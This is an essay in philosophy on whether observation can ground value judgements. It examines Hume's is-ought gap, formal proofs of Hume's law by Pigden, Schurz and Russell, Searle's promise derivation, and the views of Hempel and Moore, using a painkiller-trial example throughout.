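# Can observation ground value judgements? Facts, models, conscious beings and the inference of values from behaviour

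## What does it mean to say that facts cannot ground values?

A descriptive statement describes how things are, were or will be. A normative statement expresses a value judgement about what someone ought to do, or what is good, bad, right or wrong. Many philosophers and scientists hold that no number of descriptive statements can establish a normative one. In *Science and Religion*, Einstein (1939) told an audience at Princeton Theological Seminary that "knowledge of what is does not open the door directly to what should be". He thought that objective knowledge gives people the means to reach their ends, but that the ultimate ends come from another source, and that science cannot even prove that truth is worth seeking.

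The logical core of the view that facts cannot ground values is that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a substantive normative conclusion. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, or Hume's law, and trace it to a passage by David Hume. Someone can also reach a similar conclusion by a longer argument, from the further ideas that science gives us models of reality and never reality itself, and that things have value only relative to conscious living beings. On this argument, even human behaviour, however closely observed, cannot show what is valuable. Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what its defenders mean by "ground" and "objective".

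### From a drug trial to a prescription

Suppose researchers test a painkiller. Patients rate their pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst possible), and those who take the drug rate it two points lower on average than those who take a dummy pill. A doctor reads the result and concludes that she and her colleagues should prescribe the drug.

The result is descriptive and her conclusion is normative. A colleague who believes that pain builds character could accept every number in the trial and still refuse to prescribe, and he would have made no mistake about the trial. To get from the result to the conclusion, the doctor needs something like this:

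- The drug lowers reported pain by two points on a ten-point scale.
- Doctors should prescribe a drug that does this, unless its side effects and costs outweigh the relief.
- This drug's side effects and costs do not outweigh the relief.
- So doctors should prescribe this drug.

The conclusion now follows, but only because the second line already contains a "should". The third line is also partly normative, because saying that relief outweighs nausea involves comparing their importance as well as their size.

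The word "good" can hide the extra premise. A doctor who says "this is a good painkiller" may mean only that it lowers pain, which is a fact. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Lecture on Ethics* (1965) calls this the relative sense of "good". In this sense, a good runner covers a certain number of miles in a certain number of minutes, and the right road is the one that leads where you want to go. Wittgenstein contrasted this with an absolute sense. If a man plays tennis badly and says he doesn't want to play better, there is nothing more to say to him. If he tells a preposterous lie and says he doesn't want to behave better, people will answer that he *ought* to want to. Wittgenstein held that every relative judgement of value is really a statement of fact, and that no statement of fact is, or implies, an absolute one. "You should take this drug if you want less pain" is relative. "Doctors should relieve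 pain" is absolute, at least for anyone who thinks that a doctor with no wish to relieve pain has still gone wrong.

Medicine has a written procedure for supplying the missing premise. Many guideline panels use GRADE, a system for rating evidence and turning it into recommendations. In *Core GRADE 7*, part of the system's current short form, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) tell panels to make clear the values and preferences underlying their recommendations. The panel starts from evidence about what patients value and chooses, for each outcome, the smallest difference that patients perceive as important. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary considerations. Under *Core GRADE 7*, a strong recommendation requires that the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones. The *Neurocritical Care Society Guidelines Update*, which reviews a decade of work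 with the system, says the answer to a guideline question should be a recommendation, "not a statement of fact".

Researchers can measure the smallest important difference in pain. *Clinical importance of changes in chronic pain intensity* (2001) addresses the problem that it is unclear what a change of one or two points on the scale amounts to. Using data on 2,724 people from ten trials, the researchers compared changes in pain ratings with overall assessments of change. In *Effectiveness of Manual Therapy, Customised Foot Orthoses and Combined Therapy*, a trial of treatments for heel pain, the researchers cite a threshold of two points, or 30 per cent, but object to comparing it with a group's average, because it describes change within one patient. In *Impact of a digital mindfulness and motor imagery intervention on pain*, a before-and-after study of 203 patients, the average rating fell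 by 1.91 points, just short of two, yet 50.2 per cent of the patients had a fall of two points or more. So even if we know that a drug lowers pain by two points on average, we don't know how many patients got relief that they would call important.

These researchers have found by observation how much relief patients regard as important. That finding is a descriptive statement about patients, so the doctor still needs the premise that she should give patients relief that they regard as important. Most people accept this premise so readily that they don't notice they are assuming it.

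### Three meanings of "ground"

To ground a value judgement is to justify it by means of facts, and people use the phrase for at least three different achievements.

The strictest sense of grounding is deduction. A set of facts grounds a judgement in this sense if there is no possible situation in which the facts hold and the judgement is false. The bare trial result fails this test, as the example of the colleague who admires pain shows. Einstein also had deduction in mind when he wrote that a person could have the most complete knowledge of what is and still be unable to deduce from it what the goal of human aspirations should be.

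Facts can also support a value judgement more weakly, as evidence that makes it more credible without guaranteeing it. That all ravens seen so far have been black does not entail that all ravens are black, but it is a reason to think so. If deduction were the only way to justify a claim, most scientific claims would be unjustified, along with ethical ones. One forum post, *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, treats felt reward as evidence about one's own values. But evidence supports a claim only in combination with other beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, a suspect's fingerprints on the murder weapon are consistent with his innocence, because he might have used it as a kitchen knife. Anyone who treats pleasure as evidence of value likewise relies on a belief that connects the two, and a sceptic will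 ask where that belief came from.

The remaining sense is constitution, in which the value consists in the fact. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have deduced from the meaning of "water". Perhaps the badness of a headache similarly consists in how it feels. *Metaphysical Dependence* (Rosen 2010) defends this kind of talk, in which a thing has one property in virtue of another, against philosophers who find it obscure. Ethical naturalists, who think that moral properties are natural properties open to empirical study, often make claims of this form.

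There is also a mixed position, in which a natural fact and a moral principle together ground an obligation. In the example used in *How Principles Ground*, you ought to send a paper by the deadline because you promised to and because you ought to keep your promises. The doctor's argument has the same structure, since it combines an observed fact with a normative premise. The philosopher Selim Berker objects that moral principles already seem to incorporate claims about what grounds what. The chapter responds by separating normative grounding from metaphysical grounding.

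The distinction matters because an argument can rule out grounding in one sense without ruling it out in the others. Suppose the badness of a headache consists in how it feels. Then a sufferer knows the fact that makes the headache bad, even if no one could logically deduce "this is bad" from a description of the feeling.

### Two meanings of "objective"

A claim can be objective in the sense that its truth does not depend on anyone's opinion of it, or in the sense that people reached it by public methods that others can repeat. A claim about how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died is objective only in the first sense, because no method can now recover the number.

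The philosopher John Searle separates questions about knowledge from questions about existence. To illustrate the first, he says in *Searle vs Lawson* that Rembrandt's birth in 1606 is a matter of fact, while the claim that Rembrandt was the greatest painter who ever lived is a matter of opinion. The second concerns how things exist. Pains and itches differ from mountains and molecules because a pain exists only insofar as someone experiences it. Feelings therefore look like the standard example of something that is not objective, but Searle thinks many people confuse the two contrasts. They conclude that claims about something must be matters of opinion because it happens in a mind or from a point of view.

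A patient's pain depends on her mind, but not on her doctor's opinion of it. Often it doesn't depend on her own opinion either, since she can misremember on Friday how much it hurt on Monday, though some feelings do change with what a person believes about them. Researchers can also establish facts about pain by public methods. *Clinical important improvement of chronic pain patients in randomized controlled trials* starts from the view that pain is highly subjective and uses a standard rating scale anchored to each patient's own judgement of how much the treatment has helped.

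These methods have known faults. In the heel-pain trial, the researchers rejected one such overall rating because it requires patients to recall their earlier state and correlates with measures of physical function for only about three weeks. Measurement in physics can have a related problem. The sociologist Harry Collins used early attempts to detect gravitational waves to argue that physicists could not know a detector was reliable without first knowing its results were correct, which itself required knowing the detector was reliable. Others replied that calibration and independent checks remove this circularity.

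Some writers mean something more demanding by objectivity, a description of the world free of every perspective, which Thomas Nagel calls the view from nowhere. A room can feel hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature stays the same, and on this ideal only the temperature belongs in the description. The ideal excludes feelings from objective knowledge almost by definition. It may exclude much else too, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates the prospects of a science without perspective as "fairly slim". Anyone who argues that values cannot be objective because they involve feelings has to define objectivity either by this ideal, which is hard for science itself to meet, or by public methods, which already cover reports of pain.

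### The argument, step by step

With these distinctions in hand, the longer argument runs as follows.

1. Objective knowledge comes from observation and takes the form of models.
2. A model is not what it models.
3. Value exists only relative to conscious living beings.
4. So no model contains value.
5. So values cannot be learned by observation, including observation of behaviour.

Steps 1, 2 and 3 are premises. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences.

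Step 1 resembles Einstein's description of science, in a 1941 paper, as an attempt to reconstruct existence through concepts. It makes two claims, one about where objective knowledge comes from and one about its form. Mathematics is a difficult case for the first claim, because mathematicians prove theorems without observing anything. Simple reports such as "the patient circled a four" are difficult for the second, though a follower of Thomas Kuhn would answer that even simple observations depend on theoretical assumptions. Step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 is a substantial philosophical claim, and its phrase "relative to" is imprecise. A smoker values cigarettes that are not good for him, so being valued by a conscious being is different from being good for one.

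The inference to step 4 turns on the word "contains". A very simple model of the drug trial is the equation

R = a − 2d

where R is the average pain rating, a is the average rating without the drug, and d is 1 for patients who take it and 0 for patients who don't. There is no pain in the equation, just as there is no rain in a weather map. If "contains" means "has as an ingredient", step 4 follows easily enough, given the extra premise that an equation is not itself a conscious being for whom things matter. But "contains" could also mean "represents", and the equation does represent something about pain, although pain too exists only relative to conscious beings. On this reading steps 2 and 3 are not enough. The argument needs a premise that explains why models can represent pain and cannot represent value.

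The claim could mean that models leave out whatever exists only as someone experiences it, such as how the pain feels as opposed to how the patient rates it. Its defender would have to show that value lies in the part left out. The claim could also mean that no description of facts, however complete, includes or implies a value judgement, as Wittgenstein believed. He asked his listeners to imagine an omniscient person who writes down every movement of every body and every state of mind of every human being who ever lived. The book would describe a murder in full physical and psychological detail, but the murder would be on the same level as the falling of a stone, and any rage readers felt would be just another fact.

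Wittgenstein, in a lecture written for delivery in Cambridge between September 1929 and December 1930, said this seemed obvious to him and did not derive it from anything simpler. Anyone who uses his premise to repair step 4 no longer needs steps 2 and 3. The book Wittgenstein imagines has no gaps or errors, so the shortcomings of models cannot explain why it contains no value. Placing value in the mind does not help either, on his view, because a state of mind is a fact like any other.

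The inference to step 5 works only if "contains" means "represents". People learn about rain from dry maps, so a model can teach them about something that isn't one of its ingredients. If step 4 is true only when "contains" means "has as an ingredient", the argument uses the word in two senses. The inference also requires that whatever people learn from observation takes the form of models. Step 1 doesn't supply this, because it is partly the converse claim, that all objective knowledge comes from observation and takes the form of models. Someone who counts the felt badness of her own headache as an observation will reject the claim that step 5 needs.

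The doctor's model did not represent any "should", yet she reached a value judgement by combining the model with a normative premise. A defender of step 5 who concludes that observation cannot teach values must therefore add that nobody can learn the normative premise by observation either. Otherwise the argument supports only the claim that observation *alone* is not enough. Einstein would have been content with that claim, since he granted that intelligence has a part in forming ethical judgements.

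The last clause of step 5, about behaviour, depends on whether "values" means what people value or what is valuable. If a patient buys the painkiller, takes it and comes back for more, an observer may infer that she values relief. Economists make such inferences from purchases, and computer scientists make them with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what an agent wants from what it does. A defender of step 5 who has the first meaning in mind must show that these inferences fail, while one who has the second in mind can accept them and say that they show only what people value. But he has also accepted in step 3 that value exists only relative to conscious living beings, so the natural place to look for it is in what those beings want and feel.

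## Can an "ought" be deduced from an "is"?

The doctor in the drug trial needed a premise that already contained a "should" to conclude that doctors should prescribe the painkiller. According to Hume's law, nobody can deduce a "should" without such a premise. Since 1960, some logicians have produced arguments that seem to break the law, and others have revised it and proved versions of it. The details matter because people cite Hume's law in support of much bigger claims, such as that value judgements are never true, and the proofs don't support those claims.

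### What Hume wrote

Hume's passage on "is" and "ought" closes a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) in which he argues that people do not learn the difference between virtue and vice by reason. Just before it, he asks readers to examine a wilful murder from every side. They will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but they will not find the vice until they look within themselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. Hume compares vice to colour and heat, which the philosophers of his day placed in the perceiver's mind and not in the object.

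Hume counts the disapproval as a matter of fact, as Wittgenstein does his readers' rage, but Hume adds that it is "the object of feeling, not of reason". So he accepts something close to step 3 of the longer argument, that value depends on conscious beings, without concluding that value lies outside the world of facts.

Hume then observes that other writers on morality reason for a while in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, and suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not" in it. He says this "ought" expresses a new relation, so they should explain it and give a reason for "what seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others".

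Readers disagree about how much Hume meant by this. Until the middle of the twentieth century, they generally took him to be ruling out any such deduction. Alasdair MacIntyre rejected that reading in 1959, and some readers now think Hume was only pointing to a difficulty that he believed he could overcome. The wording gives them some support, since Hume asks for a reason and says only that the deduction "seems" inconceivable. But he also expects this small point to "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality", which suggests that he was doing more than asking for an explanation.

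The philosopher Charles Pigden has a reading that fits both remarks. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, he distinguishes conclusions that follow from a premise by logical form alone from those that follow because of what the words mean. Take the argument "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife". If the premise is true, the conclusion must be true too, because of what "bachelor" means. The logical form doesn't guarantee this, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form but a true premise and a false conclusion. To make the argument about Fritz valid by form alone, we have to add the definitional premise that no bachelor has a wife. Pigden calls such a premise a bridge principle.

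On Pigden's reading, Hume denied only that an "ought" follows from an "is" by logical form. Logicians of the time believed that the conclusion of a valid argument can contain nothing that wasn't already in its premises. Hume's logic professor at Edinburgh, Colin Drummond, taught the difference between following by form and following by matter. Hume wanted to show that nobody can prove moral truths the way people prove theorems. He thought he had already shown that only trivial moral truths are self-evident. If the rest don't follow logically from non-moral truths either, they can't be proved.

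Hume does offer bridge principles from facts to values. He says that when you call an action vicious, you *mean* only that your nature makes you feel blame when you contemplate it. Given that definition, a report of your feelings would be enough to establish that the action is vicious. Pigden thinks that Hume's bridge principles are false, but that Hume accepted them and so did not hold the stronger view that people now name after him.

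### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior attacked Hume's law with nothing more than elementary logic. Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, gives a simplified version that consists of two arguments. One of them adds an alternative to a plain fact:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

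The other removes an alternative:

- Either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. An either-or sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true, so the fact about tea is enough to make the whole sentence true, however mad the other half may be. And if one half of a true either-or sentence is false, the other half has to be true. (The second argument has a false premise, but that doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows.)

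Whether or not we classify the either-or sentence as moral, one of the two arguments has a moral conclusion and only non-moral premises. If the sentence is moral, it is the adding argument, which starts from a fact about tea. If the sentence isn't moral, it is the removing argument, because both of its premises are then non-moral and its conclusion is clearly moral.

An obvious reply is that Prior's either-or sentence is mixed, neither moral nor non-moral. Campbell Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that Prior assumed every sentence is one or the other, and that without this assumption he would be offering a false dilemma. But the either-or sentence is logically equivalent to "If tea-drinking is not common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot", and anyone who said that in earnest would be expressing a moral view. If Hume's law covers only purely moral sentences, it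 no longer rules out bare facts entailing moral views like this one.

Other awkward cases come from logic alone. A contradiction entails every sentence, including moral ones, and every premise entails "either you ought to pay or it is not the case that you ought to pay", because that sentence is true whatever happens. These cases look like tricks. An example George Mavrodes gave in 1964 is more serious. Many philosophers believe that "ought" implies "can", so that if Jones ought to pay his debt, he is able to pay it. If they are right, the factual premise that Jones is not able to pay entails that it is not the case that he ought to.

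### Replacing the moral words

Pigden's 1989 repair starts from the old idea that you can't get out of a valid argument what you didn't put in. The adding argument shows that this isn't strictly true, because New Zealanders appear in its conclusion but not in its premises. For that same reason, though, the argument's validity doesn't depend on what we claim about them. We can replace "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the argument is still valid. Pigden proved more generally that if a non-logical term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can swap it for any other term of the same grammatical type without making the argument invalid.

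In the removing argument, by contrast, changing the moral words only in the conclusion could make the argument invalid. But those words are already in a premise, so the conclusion doesn't follow from facts alone. Pigden's version of Hume's law is therefore that facts alone never entail a moral conclusion whose moral words matter to the argument's validity.

The weak point is the phrase "non-logical term". Logicians have built systems called deontic logics, in which "ought" and "may" are logical words with their own rules, like "and" and "not". In the usual systems, "if you ought to pay, then you may pay" is a truth of logic, so it follows from any premise. It is no longer a truth of logic if we replace "may" with "are forbidden to". Pigden therefore has to say that deontic logics are not really logic.

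In a 1997 proof, Gerhard Schurz treated "ought" as a logical word and examined what comes after it. If an "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace whatever the "ought" applies to and the argument will still be valid. Pigden suggests that the adding argument would work just as well if it said New Zealanders ought to be "praised pampered and preserved" instead of shot. So we can't use an "ought" derived from facts alone to choose one action over another, which is presumably what we would want an "ought" for.

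Schurz's result also requires a system of logic with no bridge principles, which here means rules that connect what is inside an "ought" with what is outside it, such as "If Jones ought to pay, Jones can pay." And Schurz has to decide in advance which words are normative. Gillian Russell objects in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) that defenders and critics of Hume's law often disagree about that.

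### Russell's ideal worlds

Russell's own approach is to ask whether a sentence's truth would change if the standards of right and wrong changed while everything else stayed the same. This approach does not depend on a list of moral words.

To make this exact, she uses models in the logician's sense. A model has a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. One of them is the actual world, and at least one is an ideal world (Russell calls these "superb"). A plain factual sentence is true in the model if it is true at the actual world. "It ought to be that such-and-such" is true in the model if such-and-such holds at *every* ideal world, and "it may be that such-and-such" is true if such-and-such holds at one or more of them.

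For Prior's example, three worlds are enough:

| World | Tea-drinking common in England? | All New Zealanders shot? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No |

Let world 1 be the actual world and world 2 the only ideal one. In this model, it is true that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If world 3 is the only ideal one instead, with the same worlds and the same facts, "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" becomes false. "Tea-drinking is common in England" stays true, because its truth depends only on the actual world.

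Russell calls a sentence normative if there is at least one model in which it is true and in which a shift of this kind makes it false. She applies the same test to a set of premises taken together. Premises that pass from true to false under no such shift are descriptive. Her theorem is then:

*If the premises are descriptive and the conclusion is normative, the premises do not entail the conclusion, unless in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true under every shift of the ideal worlds.*

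To prove this, suppose the "unless" condition fails. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and a shift of it in which the conclusion is false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true under the shift. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

Prior's adding argument goes from a descriptive premise about tea to a normative either-or conclusion, but it falls under the theorem's "unless" clause. The conclusion is normative because, if world 3 is actual, it is true when world 2 is the only ideal world and false when world 3 is. But once we assume the premise, tea-drinking is common at the actual world, so the first half of the conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal.

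The premises of the removing argument are normative when taken together. Both are true if world 3 is actual and world 2 is ideal, but the either-or premise becomes false if world 3 is ideal instead. The theorem is about descriptive premises, so this argument is not a counterexample.

Mavrodes's example also falls under the "unless" clause. If Jones pays in no possible world, then "it is not the case that Jones ought to pay" stays true whichever possible worlds we count as ideal, because he pays in none of them.

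Russell's earlier version, written with Greg Restall in *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), used a stricter test, on which a sentence counts as normative only if *every* model in which it is true has a shift that makes it false. That version needed no "unless" clause. But the either-or sentence fails the stricter test, because no shift makes it false in a model where tea-drinking is common, so Restall and Russell had to class it as neither descriptive nor normative. Peter Vranas, in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (2010), objected that the resulting law was too weak. He also argued that Hume's law was false, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory".

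That entailment is also valid in the 2022 system, because whatever holds at all possible worlds holds at all the ideal ones. So it ought to be that two and two make four. Russell puts this under the "unless" clause. This "ought" is odd because no one could violate it.

The blogger Brandon (2021), in *Russell on Barriers to Entailment*, thinks Russell has actually shown that Hume's law is false, because a barrier with exceptions is more like a gateway. He is right if the law is that no descriptive premise ever entails a normative conclusion. Russell more or less says so herself when she compares the law to the saying that you can't prove something doesn't exist, which exaggerates a good insight.

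But the exceptions are conclusions that, given the facts, would be true on any standards. The doctor's conclusion is not one of them. Among the possible worlds where the drug lowers pain by two points, doctors prescribe it in some and not in others. The colleague who admires pain has chosen his ideal worlds from those where they don't. The trial result is true whichever of these worlds we choose as ideal, so it cannot entail that doctors should prescribe the drug.

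### The same barrier elsewhere

We cannot deduce "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" from the fact that Burgess and Maclean did. The general claim is true in a model that contains only those two spies, but it becomes false when we add Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee there. The claim about Burgess and Maclean stays true however many spies we add. The reasoning is the same as before, except that we vary the number of objects in the model instead of the choice of ideal worlds.

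Likewise, nobody can deduce the future from the past, because we can change every later event in a model without changing any earlier one.

These barriers also have counterexamples in Prior's style. The philosopher G. E. Moore was an Apostle, a member of a Cambridge discussion society. It follows that either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were, and also that either Moore was an Apostle or there will be a climate catastrophe. Prior offered a neater case, of which Russell uses a variant: if it is raining, then it will be the case that it has rained. Here a truth about the future follows from one about the present. Russell's 2022 paper handles all such cases with the "unless" clause. In the versions of these two barriers that Pigden reports from Russell's 2023 book, she drops the clause and considers the premises and conclusion together. If Moore was an Apostle, the either-or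 sentence about the spies must be true, so adding more spies can't make that pair of sentences false, and the pair doesn't count as universal.

Russell adds a further barrier, to deducing sentences with words like "I" and "here" from sentences without them. She adapts an example from David Lewis, in which an angry god throws thunderbolts and a generous god showers manna. Each knows every truth that anyone can state without such words, which is about as much as the person who writes the book in Wittgenstein's example knows. Yet neither can deduce "I am the angry god". It would be strange to infer that there is no fact about which god is which.

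The parallels are the main reason to take Russell's approach seriously. Hume's law is controversial, but hardly anyone disputes that you can't deduce a universal claim from particular ones. If Hume's law holds for the same reason as these platitudes, it is much harder to reject, but also much less exciting. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann compare Hume's law with their own theorem about inferring what an agent wants from what it does.

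### Searle's promise

John Searle thought that he could derive an "ought" from an "is" without any tricks. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, begins with a man saying some words and ends with an obligation to pay. In substance the derivation goes:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith the money.
3. So Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay it.
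4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay it.
5. So Jones ought to pay it.

Searle knew there were gaps between the lines and filled them in. To get from line 1 to line 2, we need to know that both men were conscious and spoke English, that Jones was serious, that he wasn't under hypnosis or acting in a play, and so on. Searle takes all of these conditions to be empirical matters. Line 3 follows from line 2 because promising *is* placing oneself under an obligation.

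Lines 4 and 5 need the further premise that other things are equal. Smith might have released Jones from the promise, which would end the obligation. Or Jones might have a more urgent obligation, in which case he has a duty to pay Smith but ought to do something else. According to Searle, the added premises are empirical facts, descriptions of how people use words, and tautologies, and none of them is a value judgement. The conclusion is that Jones ought to pay whether or not he wants Smith to trust him.

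Critics first attacked the phrase "other things are equal". Judith and James Thomson argued in 1964 that this is a disguised moral premise, since it means that nothing cancels or outweighs Jones's duty. If his sister will starve without the five dollars, someone has to weigh the promise against her life. Searle anticipated this objection. He says there is often no reason against paying, and so nothing to weigh. If that doesn't convince the critic, Searle can move the phrase into the conclusion, so that it reads "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden agrees that this answers the objection, because a conditional "ought" can still be a moral claim, and it is enough for Searle to have derived one from facts.

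The better objection is about the word "promise". Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, distinguishes between reporting how a group uses a value-laden word and using the word oneself. He compares "promise" with words like "infidel" and "kulak". A group may have factual conditions for calling someone an infidel, but a person who uses the word without reservation also endorses the group's attitude to unbelievers. A careful speaker would say only that the man is what the group calls an infidel. Similarly, one could say only that Jones did what people who accept the institution of promising call promising. This would be perverse, since human life would hardly be tolerable without promises, but it wouldn't be illogical, and it doesn't follow from that report that Jones ought to pay.

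Searle considered something like this too. He grants that an anthropologist could put every value word in the derivation in inverted commas, so that it ended with "according to them, he ought to pay". He thinks this is irrelevant, because the derivation is valid when we take the words literally. He also thinks that whether people ought to have the institution of promising is a real question, but he considers asking whether they ought to keep their promises as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides.

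Flew would say that the normative premise enters when the words are taken literally, and this seems right. If "promise" just means saying certain words in certain circumstances, then line 2 is a fact, but line 3 doesn't follow without a further premise that people who say those words in those circumstances are bound by them. If "promise" already includes being bound, then line 3 follows from line 2, but line 2 includes more than anyone could observe by watching Jones and Smith.

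Pigden makes the same point with chess. If Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, it follows only that, according to the rules of chess, Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece. If Anand notices that the building is on fire, he ought to leave. Pigden concludes that Searle has derived only what Jones ought to do according to the rules of the promising game, an objection he credits to R. M. Hare. Hume's law is about an "ought" without that kind of qualification.

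An example from Rae Langton's *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (2015) shows why the qualification matters. A master who gives an order to a slave also creates an "ought" by speaking, and Langton uses the parallel to argue that speech acts can create bad norms as well as good ones. The slave ought to obey by the rules of slavery, but few people today would conclude that he ought to obey without that qualification. If we drop the qualification for promises but not for slaves, it is because we approve of promising and disapprove of slavery.

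Searle's derivation could not refute the versions of Hume's law that Pigden, Schurz and Russell proved. Their proofs are about what follows by logic alone, whereas his derivation depends on what "promise" and "obligation" mean, just as the inference that Fritz the bachelor has no wife depends on what "bachelor" means. But Searle does show that observers can learn quite a lot about qualified "oughts". Someone who watched Jones and Smith and knew the local customs would know what Jones owed under them.

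### What the proofs leave open

Many people take Hume's law to show that value judgements are neither true nor false. One version of this idea is non-cognitivism, on which a person who says that cruelty is wrong expresses an attitude and does not describe anything. In his 2025 review, Pigden says that Russell's theorem gives this idea no support. We can't deduce "all ravens are black" from facts about particular ravens, or tomorrow's weather from today's, yet no one concludes that universal claims or claims about the future are neither true nor false. Pigden's own proof doesn't support non-cognitivism either, since it applies to claims about hedgehogs as much as to claims about duties.

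Hume's law may still seem to conflict with another popular idea in ethics, supervenience, which holds that there can be no moral difference without a factual one. If two acts are exactly alike in every factual respect, including their motives and effects, then it can't be that one is wrong and the other is not. So the complete facts about an act settle whether it is wrong. A complete statement of the facts about a wrong act would then seem to entail that the act is wrong, which Hume's law forbids.

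Pigden answers that an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is" as a matter of logic. Suppose it is necessarily true that any act with certain factual features is wrong. That still isn't a truth of logic, so you can't deduce that an act with those features is wrong without adding that truth as a premise. Similarly, nothing could be water without being H2O, but you can't get from "there is water in this glass" to "there is H2O in this glass" by logic alone. You also need the premise that water is H2O, which chemists had to discover.

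This also helps with Jack Woods and Barry Maguire's complaint, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, that definitions in terms of models, including Restall and Russell's, interfere with substantive debates about the nature of ethics. For example, Russell shifts the ideal worlds while keeping all the facts fixed. A hedonist, who believes that goodness simply is pleasure, will say that this is impossible, because keeping the pleasures fixed keeps the goodness fixed too. If the shifts were meant to show what is really possible, Russell would be assuming that hedonism is false. But she needs them only to show what logic allows, and logic allows some things that aren't really possible, such as a world in which water isn't H2O.

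So the proofs rule out grounding in the sense of deduction, but not in the other two senses. The badness of a headache may still consist in how it feels. G. E. Moore's open-question argument is meant to rule that out too, but it needs a separate defence.

Facts may also be evidence for value judgements, even if no one can deduce the judgements from them. The barrier to deducing universal claims from particular ones is as solid as Hume's law, yet scientists routinely support universal claims with evidence from particular cases.

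The comparison is limited, though. A physicist testing a law about falling objects observes instances of the law when she sees objects fall. For observation to support the claim that pain is bad in the same way, people would need to observe instances of badness. A hedonist will say that anyone with a headache is observing one. A sceptic will reply that the person observes only the pain and then judges it to be bad.

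## Can observation discover values as facts of nature?

Even if Hume's law is true, goodness might consist in some natural fact, and observation might support value judgements without entailing them. Ethical naturalists defend one or both of these possibilities. Scientists can test some value judgements whether or not naturalism is true. The philosopher Carl Hempel described such judgements in *Science and Human Values* (1960).

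### Means and ends

Hempel asks us to suppose that careful research has shown that a strict upbringing makes children resentful, anxious and less creative, while a permissive one makes them happier and more resourceful. According to Hempel, this research would establish only that a permissive upbringing is better *if* our children are to become happy, secure and creative. He calls this a relative judgement of value. To say that an action is good for reaching a goal is to say that it will definitely or probably lead to the goal, or that without it people will definitely or probably miss the goal. That statement contains no moral words, so scientists can test it like any other claim about causes. This is roughly Wittgenstein's relative sense of "good", with the claim about means and ends spelled out.

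A categorical judgement is a claim that the goal itself is good, or better than some other goal. A doctor can learn from science that a large dose of morphine will end an incurably ill patient's unbearable pain. She may also learn how to prolong his life, and his suffering with it. Hempel thinks science cannot determine which of these she should do. In his view, "Killing is evil" expresses a standard of conduct and is neither true nor false. It doesn't describe anything we could observe directly, and he thinks it yields no predictions we could check. "Many religions condemn killing as evil", by contrast, is an ordinary factual claim.

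Hempel did not think that better science would change this. He imagined someone with a moral decision to make consulting Laplace's demon, which knows every law of nature and the exact state of the universe. The demon could describe everything that would follow from each option, however far away in space or time, but the person would still have to decide which of these futures was best. A study of human needs wouldn't help either, because it would show what to do only if it is good to satisfy needs. Since needs conflict, we would also want rules about whose needs come first. Some writers have tried to derive ethics from the theory of evolution. One version glorifies the struggle for survival, another recommends harmony, and a third sometimes puts the state above the individual. These versions conflict, so they can't all follow from one consistent theory.

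The weakest part of Hempel's case is his claim that "killing is evil" has no testable consequences. By his own account, scientists test the hypothesis that the earth is a sphere by inferring that a departing ship will seem to sink below the horizon. That inference needs other assumptions, such as that light travels in roughly straight lines. Likewise, if we assume that people tend to recoil from evil, "killing is evil" implies that they will tend to recoil from killing. The obvious reply is that people would recoil from killing even if it weren't evil, if they had simply learned to. Gilbert Harman developed that reply into a powerful argument. An older argument by G. E. Moore, if it works, shows that goodness can't be a natural property at all.

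### Moore's open question

Moore presents his argument in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "what we desire to desire". We can understand this proposal and still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a certain thing. If the definition were correct, that question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire it?", and Moore thinks it's obvious that nobody has anything so complicated in mind. Similarly, a person who asks whether pleasure is good is not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore thinks any definition of "good" would fail in the same way, and concludes that the word stands for something simple and indefinable. He allows that everything we desire to desire might still be good.

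According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of the argument in passing against Jeremy Bentham and Herbert Spencer. The argument also works with other moral words, since we can agree that an act maximises pleasure and still ask whether it is right.

Naturalists usually reply with the example of water, which is H2O even though people who knew what "water" meant could once wonder what it was made of. So an open question may show that two expressions differ in meaning, but not that they refer to different things. Goodness and pleasantness could be the same property even if "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning.

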